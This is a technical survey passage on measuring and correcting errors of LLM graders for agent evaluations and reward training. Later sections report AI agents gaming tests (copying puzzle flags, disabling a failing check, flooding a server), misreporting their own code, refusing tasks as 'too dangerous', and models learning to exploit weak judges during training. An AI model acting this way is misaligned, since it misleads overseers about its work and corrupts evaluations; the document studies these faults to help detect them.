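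Rosset and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could carry out this loop for the Universal Verifier. The human expert had run 32 experiments over three weeks, producing about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts. The AI agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, ran the verifier on Microsoft's 140 labelled trajectories, compared the verdicts with the labels, edited the verifier and repeated the process.

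In one version of the study, the agent started with blank prompts but had the expert's code and a list of high-level design principles, so much of the design was already in place. After roughly a day, its kappa levelled off at about 0.55, compared with about 0.7 for the expert. Rosset and colleagues describe this as 70% of the expert's quality in 5% of the time. One day is about 5% of the expert's three weeks, but 0.55 is nearly 80% of 0.7, so the 70% is either loose or refers to another measure. In the other version, the agent started from the expert's best verifier and reached a higher kappa than the expert had.

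The agent had to raise kappa without raising the false-pass rate, and the system automatically undid any change that broke this rule. A change that fixed ten false fails but added three false passes would count as an improvement by kappa alone, yet it could make the grader worse at supplying training rewards.

When the agent continued the expert's work, it tried ten changes and kept four. The system undid the other six, four because they added false passes and two because they lowered kappa. These decisions depended on very few trajectories. The published rates imply that only 34 of the 140 runs were process failures, so the 5.88% false-pass rate that ruled out two of the changes amounts to two false passes, probably one more than before.

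Kappa also varied by chance. With identical prompts, it ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 because the model wrote somewhat different rubrics each time. The agent's sixth run seemed to be a breakthrough. In that run, the judge that decides the outcome received the rubric score and had to name a specific critical problem before failing a trajectory that scored 95% or more. The next two changes appeared to lower kappa, so the system undid them. The agent then reran the verifier unchanged, got a kappa of 0.64 and concluded that the sixth run had been lucky. It restored one of the two rejected changes and kept it.

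Rosset and colleagues still call the change in the sixth run the most effective. The rerun weakens that claim. The change also makes the outcome verdict depend partly on the process score, though the verifier was supposed to keep the two separate. Some of the agent's lead over the expert may also be luck, since the best of several noisy scores on the same 140 runs is likely to be too high.

The agent that started from blank prompts missed the ideas behind the expert's largest gains. The expert had noticed the verifier failing runs over minor issues, such as an unproven assumption that most Coursera courses can be audited for free, and had concluded that it should separate nitpicks from critical failures. The agent usually adjusted a threshold or tightened the wording to address one failure at a time. It used Opus 4.6, which is well behind today's best models, so a newer agent might do better.

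The agent was good at refining ideas the expert had already found. It added a concrete test for nitpicks, "Would a reasonable user say this output is useful?", which fixed more than ten false fails. It also found that the judge overlooked rules buried in about 1,800 lines of prompts, so before giving a verdict, the judge now had to fill in a field confirming that it had checked certain rules.

### Evolving a rubric from known outcomes

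A more automatic method changes only the text of the rubric. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called RubricForge, which uses Qwen2.5-7B as the judge and keeps its weights fixed.

The search starts from a competent generic rubric. The judge uses it to grade four training trajectories whose outcomes are known. A language model then receives the rubric, the trajectories that the judge got wrong and their true outcomes, and revises the rubric. It is instructed to describe evidence visible in the trajectory, such as a tool error, without mentioning the known outcome. After many revisions, the researchers keep the rubric whose grades best match the known outcomes in a separate validation set and make no further changes to it.

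The tests used τ-bench, which simulates customer service for shops and airlines, and WebShop. The τ-bench data consisted of 85 trajectories for training, 26 for validation and 62 for the final test. The table compares the generic rubric with the evolved one.

| Error on test trajectories | Generic rubric | Evolved rubric |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench failures that the judge passed | 9 of 52 | 6 of 52 |
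| τ-bench successes that the judge failed | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| WebShop failures that the judge passed | 23 of 47 | 22 of 47 |

False passes on τ-bench fell from nine to six, a drop of a third rather than the roughly half that Quinn and colleagues report. The two rubrics gave different verdicts on only three τ-bench runs. The evolved rubric was right on all three, but two equally good rubrics would produce a split that one-sided about a quarter of the time. The judge is also still poor, since it passes only two of the ten successful runs, and six of the eight runs it passes are failures. If its score were used as a training reward, most of the reward would go to failed runs.

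The three corrected verdicts show the kind of error that the method can fix. In one run, a booking tool reported that the payment amount did not add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. The judge passed this run with high confidence under the generic rubric and failed it under the evolved one. However, in failing the run, the judge mainly cited a criterion about verifying the customer's identity, which had nothing to do with the payment.

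The evolved rubric also counts some signs of failure as failures. For example, it penalizes the agent for any "order not found" message, even if the agent mistyped the order number and then corrected it. When the researchers removed one criterion at a time, three of the five made no difference to the test results, and removing the one about tool errors reduced false passes from six to five. Only the criterion about fulfilling the customer's request clearly helped.

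Quinn and colleagues expect their rubric to work with other judges because it is plain text, but they tested it with only one judge. The rubric mostly made that judge, a weak one, stricter. On RuVerBench, strict prompts helped the three weakest judges and hurt the three strongest, so the rubric may not help a stronger judge. Each benchmark got its own rubric, so it is also unknown whether a rubric transfers to other tasks.

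### Training the judge itself

He et al. at Meta changed the judge's weights instead of its instructions. For each response, hired experts marked every criterion as met or unmet and wrote down their reasons. The researchers first trained the judge, Llama 4 Maverick, to reproduce these evaluations on about 5,000 prompts. They then used reinforcement learning on about 14,000 prompts, where the judge generated its own reasons and verdicts and was rewarded for the share of verdicts that matched the expert's.

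| Judge | Average F1 against human labels |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick before training | 0.515 |
| After supervised training | 0.656 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.728 |
| o3-mini, for comparison | 0.723 |

He and colleagues call these figures human agreement, but 0.728 doesn't mean that the judge agreed with people on 73% of the criteria. As with the detectors of rubric faults, a high F1 is possible without reading anything. If "met" is the positive verdict and $p$ is the share of criteria that the responses truly meet, a judge that passes everything has

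$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

which reaches 0.728 when $p$ is only 57%. The four judges graded the same held-out responses, so the comparison between them is fair, and training clearly helped. But the score can't show how often the trained judge gives false passes.

He and colleagues also found the trained judge harder to fool with self-praise. They give an example but no rate, and they still needed the extra criteria against self-praise.

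These judges graded chat responses. Labelling agent trajectories on this scale would be expensive, at about $190,000 for one criterion on each of 19,000 trajectories, based on RuVerBench's cost of roughly $10 per case. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this cost by training small judges on GPT-4o's verdicts. A judge trained this way also learns GPT-4o's mistakes, which won't show up when it is tested against more GPT-4o verdicts, as it is in the study.

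### Keeping the test labels separate

Each revision may overfit the labelled set instead of improving the grader. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), tuning a judge on 20 labelled samples raised its alignment with people from 0.80 to 0.86 on ten other samples. On completeness, half-point disagreements fell from seven to five, a change so small that it could easily be chance.

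The held-back cases should also come from different tasks. Otherwise, details of a task that enter the rubric from one trajectory can improve its results on another trajectory of the same task. Quinn and colleagues therefore kept all the runs of a task on the same side of the split. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which develops rubrics for sections of research papers, trains on eight papers and tests on five others. It also limits the length of the prompt that generates the rubrics, so the model revising the prompt has to merge criteria rather than add a new one for every failure.

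Test cases can leak into a prompt more directly, for example as a worked example that gives the right verdict for one of the labelled runs. When the Microsoft study started from blank prompts, a second AI agent checked every revision for memorised test cases. This check can catch a copied case, but probably not a general-sounding rule that happens to suit two or three runs. Like the expert, the first agent tuned the verifier on the same 140 runs used to measure its success, so its results show how well it fitted those labels.

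A held-back set loses its value if the developer consults it after every revision and keeps whatever scores best. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, offer a statistical remedy. They designed it for filters that block attacks, but the calculation also works for false passes. A prompt is acceptable only if an upper bound on its error rate, measured on separate data, stays below a chosen cap. When a grader passes none of $m$ failed runs, the bound is

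$$\text{upper bound} = 1 - \left(\frac{\delta}{N}\right)^{1/m}$$

Here $N$ is the number of versions being compared and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With $\delta$ and the cap both at 5%, testing one version takes 59 failed runs, and choosing among 32 versions takes 126. Microsoft's set appears to contain 59 outcome failures, just enough to test one version.

This formula assumes that the developer wrote all the versions without looking at the test data. When revisions are based on earlier test results, Jawad and colleagues limit the feedback to either confirmation that a prompt passed or a rounded error rate, and the search must stop after a limited number of failed checks.

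The simplest precaution is to stop revising the grader before using it. *Skill Coverage* (2026) compared its judge with two human annotators on a sample, then froze the prompt, the evidence format and the label definitions before applying them to the full benchmark.

### Copying the annotators' habits

A large, separate test set can't expose a bias that all the labels share. *When Gradients Collide* (2026) warns that optimised judge prompts inherit biases from human annotations and the underlying model, and recommends auditing these prompts before sensitive use. If the experts who label loan memos tend to pass anything with a neat table, a revised rubric may start rewarding tables, and its agreement with those experts will improve.

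Quinn and colleagues kept annotators' habits out of their labels by using outcomes checked by a program. Odd habits are easier to spot in the data from He and colleagues, who collected a written reason for every verdict but then trained the judge to reproduce those reasons. Microsoft's annotators followed the same principles that guided the verifier's design, so high agreement with them partly shows that the verifier follows those principles. The outside annotators at Browserbase were a partial safeguard, although they saw the verifier's reasoning before giving their final labels.

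A rubric can also get worse while its score barely changes. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), researchers trained a model to write rubrics, then rewarded it when its rubrics predicted which of two responses people preferred. After the reward training, the model's criteria matched experts' criteria less closely, but its rubrics predicted preferences about as accurately as before. An expert therefore has to read the revised rubric as well as its score.

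The loop also has to continue once the grader is in use, because the cases it grades will change. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, simulated this with a stream of 500 turns from shopping conversations and revised the judge's prompt up to six times, using only cases it had already graded. The revisions restored the judges' agreement with people after the researchers changed the mix of cases, but no revision method or schedule was best for both judges they tested. They also warn that correcting known failures can make the judge misgrade cases it used to handle well, so a developer should rerun the old labelled cases along with the new ones.

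## Checking scores across thousands of rollouts

A grader can score ten thousand rollouts in the time experts take to re-grade two hundred. If the developer picks those two hundred at random, they can use the experts' grades to correct the success rate the grader reports for all ten thousand. Experts should also read some rollouts that look odd, because a random sample of that size can easily miss a rare fault.

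### How errors distort a success rate

Let $\theta$ be the true success rate, $a$ the grader's false-pass rate and $b$ its false-fail rate. The grader passes a share $1-b$ of the successes and a share $a$ of the failures, so it reports

$$p = \theta(1-b) + (1-\theta)a$$

Suppose half the runs truly succeed. With the 1% false-pass rate and 32% false-fail rate that Rosset and colleagues measured on Microsoft's labelled runs, the Universal Verifier would pass 0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 34.5%, of all runs. The older WebVoyager verifier, with a 45% false-pass rate and a 24% false-fail rate, would pass 60.5% of the same runs.

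Grading more rollouts doesn't bring the measured rate closer to the true rate. With 10,000 rollouts, the usual 95% confidence interval around 34.5% extends only about one point either way, but it misses the true rate by 15 points.

False positives and false negatives cancel only when the agent's true success rate is $a/(a+b)$, where $a$ is the verifier's false positive rate and $b$ is its false negative rate. For the Universal Verifier this rate is 3%, so it understates the success rate of almost any agent worth testing. For the WebVoyager verifier it is 65%, so it overstates the success rate of every agent below that level.

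### Working back to the true rate

The formula for $p$ rearranges to $p = a + \theta(1-a-b)$, which gives

$$\theta = \frac{p-a}{1-a-b}$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Here it gives the true rate for both graders, since 0.335/0.67 and 0.155/0.31 both equal 0.5.

The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. When J is small, a modest mistake in the measured error rates changes the corrected rate a lot. If the false-fail rate measured on the expert sample is ten points too high, the corrected rate rises from 50% to 59% for the Universal Verifier and to 74% for the WebVoyager verifier.

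The error rates come from a limited number of expert labels, so the corrected rate needs an interval that allows for this. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, base theirs on this variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 a(1-a)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2\, b(1-b)}{m_1}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of rollouts the grader scored, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of labelled rollouts that truly failed and truly succeeded. When $n$ is 10,000, the first term is close to zero, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the expert labels.

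### What two hundred expert labels buy

Prediction-powered inference uses the labels more directly. The developer starts with the grader's pass rate on all the rollouts, then adds the experts' pass rate minus the grader's on a random sample. Suppose experts pass 100 of 200 sampled rollouts and the Universal Verifier passes 69. The difference is 31 in 200, or 15.5 percentage points. If the verifier's pass rate on all the rollouts is 34.5%, the corrected estimate is 50%.

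A refinement called PPI++ reduces the grader's influence when the grader is poor. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it as

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{labelled}})$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is the experts' pass rate on the sample, and the other two terms are the grader's pass rates on all the rollouts and on the sample. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the simple version above. PPI++ chooses the $\lambda$ that makes the variance smallest, and for a useless grader that is close to 0, which leaves the experts' labels alone.

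The table gives the results of these formulas for 10,000 graded rollouts and 200 expert labels, assuming that half of all the rollouts and half of the labelled ones truly succeed. Each figure is the distance in percentage points from the estimate to either end of its 95% interval.

| Method | Universal Verifier | WebVoyager verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone, ignoring the grader | 6.9 | 6.9 |
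| Rogan-Gladen | 7.1 | 21.0 |
| Prediction-powered, simple version | 5.3 | 8.1 |
| PPI++ | 5.0 | 6.6 |

With the better grader and the best method, 200 expert labels combined with ten thousand automatic verdicts give about as precise an estimate as 390 expert labels alone. That is a useful saving, but the developer still needs about half the expert labels. With the poorer grader, the verdicts add almost nothing, and the Rogan-Gladen correction gives an interval three times as wide as the one from the expert labels alone.

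Lee and colleagues give a condition for when the Rogan-Gladen correction improves on using expert labels alone. If a judge's two error rates are equal, both must be below about 15%, even at a 50% success rate, which is the most favorable case. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another set of compared answers.

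The correction improves if the developer uses more labels to estimate the error rate that contributes more to the uncertainty. Lee and colleagues start with about ten labelled successes and ten labelled failures, roughly estimate both error rates, and divide the remaining labels accordingly. For the Universal Verifier, whose false-pass rate is tiny, labelling about 165 successes and 35 failures would reduce the 7.1 in the table to 6.0. The developer can't find those successes by picking rollouts the grader passed, because that sample would contain no false fails and the estimated false-fail rate would be zero.

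All these figures also assume that the rollouts are independent, but they rarely are. Ten thousand rollouts may be sixteen attempts at each of 625 tasks. If a rubric contains the wrong cash balance, the grader will probably fail every correct memo for that task, so labelling ten of them adds little to labelling one. One rollout from each of 200 tasks is therefore a much better sample than ten rollouts from each of 20. Fiedler calculates intervals with the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the sample and recalculates the result. Each redraw should pick whole tasks, and when comparing two agents it should keep their attempts at the same task together.

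### When the correction fails

Rogan-Gladen and the prediction-powered methods fail under different conditions. Suppose the developer labels 200 rollouts, improves the agent and reuses the old labels. The true success rate rises from 50% to 70%, while the Universal Verifier's error rates stay the same. The verifier now marks 47.9% of rollouts as successes. The prediction-powered methods add the old difference of 15.5 points and get 63.4%, which is too low, while Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 70%. Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan-Gladen partly for this reason, but it works only if the error rates stay the same.

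Microsoft's results suggest that assumption can fail badly. For example, Fara-7B scored 74.6% on the WebVoyager benchmark with the benchmark's own verifier and 37.9% with the Universal Verifier. Both labelled sets in CUAVerifierBench contain runs by the same agent on other tasks, so either set could supply the error rates used to correct the scores.

| Source of the error rates | Benchmark's verifier, corrected | Universal Verifier, corrected |
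|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's labelled runs | 95% | 55% |
| Browserbase's labelled runs | 52% | 49% |

The two graders nearly agree in the second row, but that could be luck, because Browserbase's false-fail rates come from only about 17 successful runs. The graders' figures in the first row can't both be right, since they scored largely the same runs.

Applying Fara-7B's error rates to a different agent gives an even worse estimate. The benchmark's verifier passed 90.6% of runs by an agent built on GPT-5. At the 24% false-fail rate from Microsoft's runs, a flawless agent would score only 76%, so the formula gives the GPT-5 agent a true success rate of 147%. Because that is impossible, the developer can at least tell that the error rates don't apply. If the agent had scored 70%, the formula would have given 81%, which is believable but just as unfounded.

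The most dangerous use of the formula is comparing two models with one shared set of error rates. Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, an exam with known answers, by having language models judge the responses of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The table shows each method's result with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
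|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. It often passed Gemma's wrong answers, and it failed so many of Gemma's correct ones that Gemma's raw score fell below Qwen's. The shared correction divided this false gap by a small J, which widened it. Only PPI++ correctly ranked Gemma ahead, but its interval still excluded the true value.

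The judge in this example was very poor, and a better one does less harm. Suppose two agents both succeed half the time, and a grader wrongly passes 5% of each agent's failures. It wrongly fails 10% of the first agent's successes and 20% of the second's, perhaps because the second formats its work unusually. The raw scores differ by 5 points, and correcting both with the first agent's error rates widens the gap to 5.9 points. This error is much smaller than the one in the biology result, but it would be enough to reorder closely ranked agents on a leaderboard.

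Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. A large difference rules out sharing the labels, but a small one doesn't prove that sharing is safe. In mathematics, for example, the two models were almost level, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

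### Which rollouts the experts should read

The estimate requires a random sample, but one can easily miss rare faults, so finding them takes a more deliberate search. If 1% of rollouts contain a certain kind of cheating, a random sample of 200 has an 87% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1% do, the chance is 18%.

In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, METR and several other organizations list the kinds of transcript most worth reading. The table combines some of their suggestions with others that follow from the faults described so far.

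| Rollouts to pull | What they may reveal |
|---|---|
| The highest scores | Copied answers, or work written to suit the rubric |
| Successes with unusually few steps | A shortcut |
| Tasks where the score suddenly rose | A new habit that happens to suit a bug in the test |
| Cases where judges disagree | An unclear criterion |
| Scores just above or below the pass mark | Small grading errors that decide the result |
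| Hard tasks solved by an agent that fails easy ones | A leaked answer, or a broken easy task |
| Runs that ended at a step limit or a tool error | A fault in the environment |
| The first runs on a new type of task | A rubric or evidence step that doesn't suit the task |

Reviewers can read some of the selected transcripts only in part. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading just the start and end, or about five turns on either side of a particular event.

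The developer must keep these targeted cases separate from the random sample or weight them properly. Suppose judges disagree on 500 of 10,000 rollouts. Experts re-grade 100 of those and find 40 wrong verdicts, then re-grade 100 of the remaining 9,500 and find two. Pooling the cases suggests an error rate of 21%. Weighting each group by its share of the rollouts gives 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 3.9%. This works only if the experts re-grade a random sample from each group. If somebody picked the most suspicious disagreements instead, the developer can use those cases to learn what went wrong, but not to estimate the error rate.

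### Why most flags for a rare fault are false

A developer with thousands of transcripts will probably have a language model look for cheating first. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST built such a tool to search its old evaluation logs. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found that OpenAI's o4-mini had passed 5 of 498 tasks (about 1%) with changes that satisfied the tests but would clearly fail as real repairs.

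Suppose the same share of 10,000 rollouts involves cheating, and a reviewing model flags 90% of those rollouts and 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 15% of the flags are correct, although the reviewer is right about 95% of all runs. If the true rate of cheating were 0.1%, about 2% of the flags would be correct. The reviewer is still useful because it reduces the number of transcripts people have to check from 10,000 to 585. But a developer who automatically gave every flagged run a zero would do so to more than five runs without cheating for each run with it. Publishing the 5.9% flag rate as the rate of cheating would overstate cheating almost sixfold.

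A second reviewer with the same error rates would cut the flags to 81 real cases and 25 false ones if its mistakes were independent of the first reviewer's. They usually aren't, so the real improvement would be smaller. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a tool that has three models rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and reports cases that average at least 5.

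Giving the reviewers more information also helps. On hacking puzzles, where an agent has to find a hidden string called a flag, CAISI's reviewers kept mistaking legitimate solutions for cheating because puzzle designers hide flags in such strange places. The reviewers became much more reliable once they could see the intended solution. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with an oversensitive reviewer and tightening its instructions as people check the cases it reports, because a developer can remove false alarms later but may never learn about a kind of cheating that the reviewer missed.

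### Random noise and consistent error

Scale's judge gave identical files scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. The mean is 0.10 and the standard deviation is about 0.09, though three scores give only rough estimates of both. If this spread is typical, averaging nine gradings would reduce the noise to about 0.03.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the developer uses the scores. Across 10,000 rollouts, independent noise of 0.09 per score moves the average by only about 0.001. The noise matters much more for a single rollout. If the pass mark were 0.15, the same file would fail twice and pass once. In group-relative training, noise could put two equally good attempts on opposite sides of the group average, and the model would learn from a score difference that reflects only noise.

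Repeated grading doesn't reduce an error that the judge makes every time. One example is the correct memo that scored 0.5 instead of 0.98 because its charts never reached Scale's judge. If $c$ is the consistent error, $\sigma$ the random noise and $k$ the number of gradings, the typical size of the total error is

$$\sqrt{c^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}}$$

With $c$ at 0.48 and $\sigma$ at 0.09, a single grading is off by about 0.49, and the average of a hundred gradings is still off by 0.48. Voting can make the result less accurate when a judge is usually wrong about a criterion, as happened with one model on RuVerBench.

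To separate the two, a developer can grade perhaps fifty labelled trajectories five times each. The spread among the five scores for a trajectory measures the noise, and the gap between their average and the expert's score mostly measures the consistent error. Some systems, such as the Universal Verifier, write a new rubric for each grading, so the developer should keep the rubric fixed during this test. Otherwise, differences between rubrics would look like noise from the judge.

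Code checks easily pass a repeatability test. Shi and colleagues report that Scale's code-based grader gave all three copies the same score. But their 25 code checkers that gave full marks to a document with a corrupted key number would presumably have made the same mistake every time.

### What reading transcripts has revealed

People found most of the faults in this area by reading what the agent had done. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, published in January 2026, says the company doesn't take a score at face value until someone has examined the evaluation and read some transcripts. Its clearest example is Claude Opus 4.5, which first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research. A researcher found that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness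 that made an exact match impossible. The model scored 95% after these problems were fixed, but Anthropic also gave the agent a less restrictive framework to work in, so the grader doesn't account for the whole difference.

Anthropic describes a subtler fault in METR's tests. Some tasks asked the agent to reach a stated score, but the grader required it to exceed that score. Models that followed the instruction failed, while models that ignored it and kept going passed. Because the error rate depended on how closely a model followed instructions, a correction shared across models doesn't work.

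A sudden gain deserves the same suspicion as a low score. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* reports a case from Marius Buleandra of Anthropic, in which a newer model beat its predecessor by nine points on a data-analysis test. Before sending the result to the research team, Buleandra read the transcripts and found that the newer model had developed a habit of adding LIMIT clauses, which cap how many rows a database query returns. This sensible habit happened to avoid a defect in the test software. When Buleandra fixed the defect, much of the gain disappeared.

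The defect lowered the older model's score in that case, and no cheating was involved. Re-grading the final answers might not have exposed the problem, because the newer model's answers may well have been correct. Comparing the two models' transcripts for the same task showed where they diverged.

CAISI found agents that exploited loopholes. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles from past competitions, GPT-5 found walkthroughs online and copied the flag. In another test, GPT-4o had to take a server offline by exploiting a particular software flaw, but it sent the server an endless stream of random data instead. The server stopped responding, so the grader passed the run. In one coding task, o4-mini disabled an internal check instead of fixing the bug that made the check fail.

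Successful cheating was rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, but attempts were much more common. Every model in its Cybench review tried at least once to guess a flag without solving the puzzle, and no guess worked. Such attempts could succeed if the environment changed. CAISI also notes in the review's *Background* that loopholes make comparisons unfair, because they penalize models that stick to the intent of the task.

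Some of these old logs come from models much less capable than today's, and newer models' transcripts can be harder to interpret. In November 2026, peralice looked at runs by Claude Fable 5.2 that a grader had marked as cheating. After skimming them, peralice thought the grader had bugs, because the model's account of its solutions seemed honest. A closer look at the code showed that the grader was right. The model had said its solutions used certain numbers, but the numbers in the code were slightly different, which materially changed what the solutions did.

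If peralice had "fixed" the grader after the first reading, the grader would have started passing those runs. This mistake is easy to make because people who skim a transcript tend to read the agent's explanations, which are much easier to follow than its code. Before overruling a grader, a reviewer should check the evidence it cited, which here meant comparing the numbers in the explanation with those in the program.

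Keyword searches can't replace this reading either. In a worked example, Dubois and colleagues investigated unexpectedly low scores on Cybench and discovered that agents were abandoning tasks as "too dangerous". A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few cases but missed others because the models refused in many different ways.

### When to recalibrate

A change to the judge takes the least work to deal with, because the developer can measure the new judge's error rates on the trajectories that experts have already labelled. The same is true of a new prompt or output format. Arize advises recording the judge model, prompt, rubric and output format together as one version. Otherwise, a benchmark can appear to improve when only the judge has changed.

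A new agent, or a much-changed version of the same one, needs new labels, so a training run may need several sets. CAISI recommends reviewing transcripts again for each new model, since each may find new ways to cheat.

| What changed | What to do before trusting the scores |
|---|---|
| The judge model, its prompt or the output format | Re-grade the stored labelled trajectories |
| The wording of a criterion | Recheck the labels it affects, then re-grade |
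| The agent | Have experts label a random sample of its rollouts |
| The type of task | Collect new labels and test the rubric with deliberately bad work |
| The agent's tools or the software that prepares the evidence | Confirm that the judge still receives everything, then re-grade |
| The pass rate, for no known reason | Read transcripts from before and after the change |

The judge can also change without the developer's knowledge if another company hosts the model and updates it. Regularly re-grading a fixed set of stored trajectories would reveal this, as long as the developer allows for noise. Suppose a judge passed 40 of 100 stored trajectories last month and passes 46 now, because eight verdicts changed from fail to pass and two from pass to fail. If each changed verdict were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in nine. The developer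 should therefore grade the set a few more times before concluding that the judge has become more lenient.

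## What happens when a model is trained against the grader

A grader's error rates are measured on the work the model was producing when experts labelled it, and training changes that work. Each false pass reinforces the behaviour that led to it, so over many rounds of training the model produces more work that the grader wrongly passes.

A low false-pass rate at the start of training gives less protection than one might expect. Suppose 1% of loan memos contain a line that fools the grader, and each round of training raises the odds of that line by a tenth. After 48 rounds, about half the memos contain it. Starting from 0.01%, reaching half would take 97 rounds, so making the trick a hundred times rarer only doubles the time. Very rare tricks probably spread more slowly in real training, because the model has to write one before the grader can reward it.

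Almost all the experiments on this question used fairly small models (1.7 to 32 billion parameters) that wrote a single answer to each prompt. Only two of the studies here involve agents. One trained a small search agent on rubrics, and the other tested unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3, partly on agentic coding tasks.

### A weak judge, a strong judge and a reference panel

Mahmoud and colleagues, whose medical model learned to write long and less accurate answers, also measured how often training led the judge into error. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its grades were never used as the reward. The table compares the two judges' verdicts with the panel's majority verdict before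 training.

| | Agreed with panel | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak judge, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Strong judge, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Weak judge, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Strong judge, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

These are shares of all criteria, so the false-pass rate among criteria that truly fail is higher than the figure in the middle column. A developer on a budget might still accept the weak judge for medicine, since it is right about five times out of six and the strong judge costs much more to run.

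To see what training did to these figures, Mahmoud and colleagues graded answers to 300 test prompts in each field every 25 training steps. They looked only at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge passed at this check but had failed at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

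If the judge newly credits criteria worth 20 points and the panel unanimously rejects 8 points' worth, the rate is 40%.

Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of the new credit the model earned was credit that no panel member would have given. Under the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When the researchers trained larger 14B and 32B models with the weak judge in medicine, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

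The rise in the rate of false credit is more informative than its level. The rate would be above zero even if the model had not learned to exploit the judge, because some criteria are newly credited only because the judge reversed its verdict on a borderline answer, and such verdicts are wrong unusually often. In the weak-judge runs, the amount of false credit grew along with the rate, since the training judge's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. The rising rate alone would not show this, as it could also rise if the model ran out of real improvements. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at its last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316.

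The panel is made of language models, but it agrees with medical and scientific experts about as well as those experts agree with each other. The weak judge is an old model, and a developer could now get a much better one for the same price. A careful developer today would therefore probably see a figure closer to the strong judge's 15% to 21%, at least on tasks like these.

### Three kinds of judge error

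Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases of credit that the panel had unanimously rejected and sorted them by cause. The examples below are from the loan memo.

| Kind of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Partial compound: the work meets part of a criterion with several requirements | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the broken condition and the quarter, and the memo gives only the condition |
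| Implicit as explicit: the judge fills in something the work never states | 34.6% | The memo says that cash was low, and the judge credits it with reporting a breach |
| Imprecise verification: the work covers the topic but not the specific claim | 29.4% | The memo discusses the loan conditions in general, and the judge credits it with naming the broken one |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from basic limits of judging by rubric rather than one model's blind spots. The stable mix also means that the errors experts find before training are a reasonable guide to which kinds will multiply later, but not to how frequent they will become.

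In the largest group, 32.9% of all cases, the criterion requires two things and the answer supplies only one. Splitting such criteria in two would probably prevent some of these errors and cost much less than using a better judge, though the experiment didn't test this.

### A warning signal from the model's own probabilities

Running three frontier models at every check is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge at all. It compares how the model writes with and without the rubric in front of it:

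1. The researchers put the rubric in the model's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts.
2. They calculate how probable the model finds each of those answers when it can see the rubric.
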